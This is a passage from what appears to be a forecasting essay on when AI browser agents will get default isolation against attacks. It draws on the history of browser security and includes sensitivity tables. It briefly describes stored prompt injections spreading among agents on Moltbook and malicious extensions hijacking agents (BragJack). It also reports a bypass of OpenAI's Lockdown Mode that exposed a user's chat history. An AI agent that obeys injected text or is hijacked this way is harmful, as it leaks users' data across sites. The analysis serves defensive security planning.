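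The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes injections on a network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Some were stored and took effect later, which makes the cause hard to trace. Researchers found that one malicious actor was responsible for most of the injections they observed there. One person with a few agents could therefore reach many others, much as one user's Samy worm spread across MySpace in 2005. However, agents from different vendors respond differently to the same text, which may slow a worm more than any obstacle the Samy worm faced.

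Extensions and tools are the hardest type to place. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack that could manipulate agents in five products. Demonstrations alone would put this type near the top of the list. It is lower because the attacker must first get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer, and such an extension can already do a lot of damage without an agent. Criminals will have more reason to use this route when injections on web pages stop working and when many more companies supply tools to agents. In the one case of confirmed harm so far, agents downloaded malicious extensions, but the extensions did not take control of the agents, so the case doesn't settle where this type belongs.

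Exceptions and side channels matter most once a boundary works, because until then attackers have easier options. Bugs of this kind, such as image theft and timing leaks, remained after Chrome introduced site isolation. The search for such gaps can begin within months. In November 2026, five months after OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed it and reached a user's entire chat history. OpenAI patched the gap.

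Future exceptions to agent isolation may come from efforts to spare users from constant approval requests. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab describes a system that predicts which permissions a user would grant an agent. This could make strict boundaries bearable, but each permission it wrongly granted would open a boundary without the user's knowledge.

The browser record doesn't support a strict order. Web developers knew about visited-link leaks in about 2000, years before the Samy worm. There is perhaps a one in six chance that all five types of agent incident will cause confirmed harm in exactly this order, and a slightly better than even chance that theft across sites will come first.

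### How far the answer moves

The next table shows how the median date for a default defence shifts when one assumption is changed at a time. The baseline uses a clock starting in February 2023, six browser classes and a speed of 2.5.

| Assumption | Median date |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2032 |
| Clock starts in September 2022 | 2031 |
| Clock starts in October 2025 | 2034 |
| Any one browser class left out | 2031 or 2033 |
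| Request forgery and clickjacking counted as one case | 2033 |
| Agents 4 times as fast as browsers | 2028 |
| Agents 1.5 times as fast | 2038 |
| Agents no faster than browsers | 2045 |

The start date is debatable, but it changes the forecast by only about three years. The adjustment for speed changes it by seventeen years and has the least evidence behind it, so it is the first number worth checking for anyone who disagrees with the forecast.

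Six cases may still be too few, even though leaving out one class changes the median very little. If the lag for agents, before any adjustment for speed, is a random draw from the same distribution as the six browser lags, it is equally likely to fall in any of seven ranges: below the shortest lag, above the longest, or in one of the five gaps between. Agents have already outlasted the shortest lag, which leaves six ranges. The chance that they will outlast every browser class is therefore at least one in six.

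The cases in the table of lags are also not fully independent, because every end date records a decision by Google about Chrome. If Google had been more cautious about breaking websites, several lags would have been longer. The timing of agent isolation similarly depends on a few companies. Many agentic browsers use Chromium, so a good default from Google could spread to its competitors quickly, and a mistake in shared code could expose many products at once. This makes very early and very late dates more likely than if twenty vendors were working independently.

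### Observations that would change the forecast by 2028

By the end of 2028, the following observations should help show whether the forecast is too slow, with safe defaults arriving well before its dates, or too fast, with them arriving well after.

| Subject | Forecast too slow | Forecast too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | All users have separate lists for reading and acting, with no general bypass for a year | Google loosens its limits because they stop ordinary tasks |
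| Other vendors | At least two of Atlas, Comet, Edge and Claude for Chrome limit origins by default | Chrome is still the only one |
| Repeated tests | Adapted attacks leak data in under 1% of runs on three leading products, even if the user approves everything | They still work in more than half of runs on two leading products |
| Standards | The W3C finishes rules for separating content that agents read | Websites widely use WebMCP while every script on a page still has the same access to its tools |
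| Field data | Two vendors publish comparable yearly rates of successful attacks | No vendor publishes any |
| Incidents | Agents are much more common, and independent investigators look for cross-site theft but find very little | One injection spreads to more than 10,000 users |

No single row should change the forecast much. A large worm, for example, would show that agents were unsafe in 2028, but it could also frighten vendors into acting sooner. Three or more observations from the "too slow" column would justify moving the median date for a default defence to about 2029, or to 2036 or later if they came from the other column.

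Two years without incidents would be harder to interpret. Willison's repeated prediction of a major attack shows how long a real weakness can exist without a famous disaster, and Jagielski's poll shows that some researchers expected this. A lack of incidents should therefore change the forecast only if someone has looked for them carefully. The predicted order of incidents is easier to test. It would be wrong if extensions, tools or side channels caused confirmed losses for thousands of users before anyone had confirmed a theft of data across sites.
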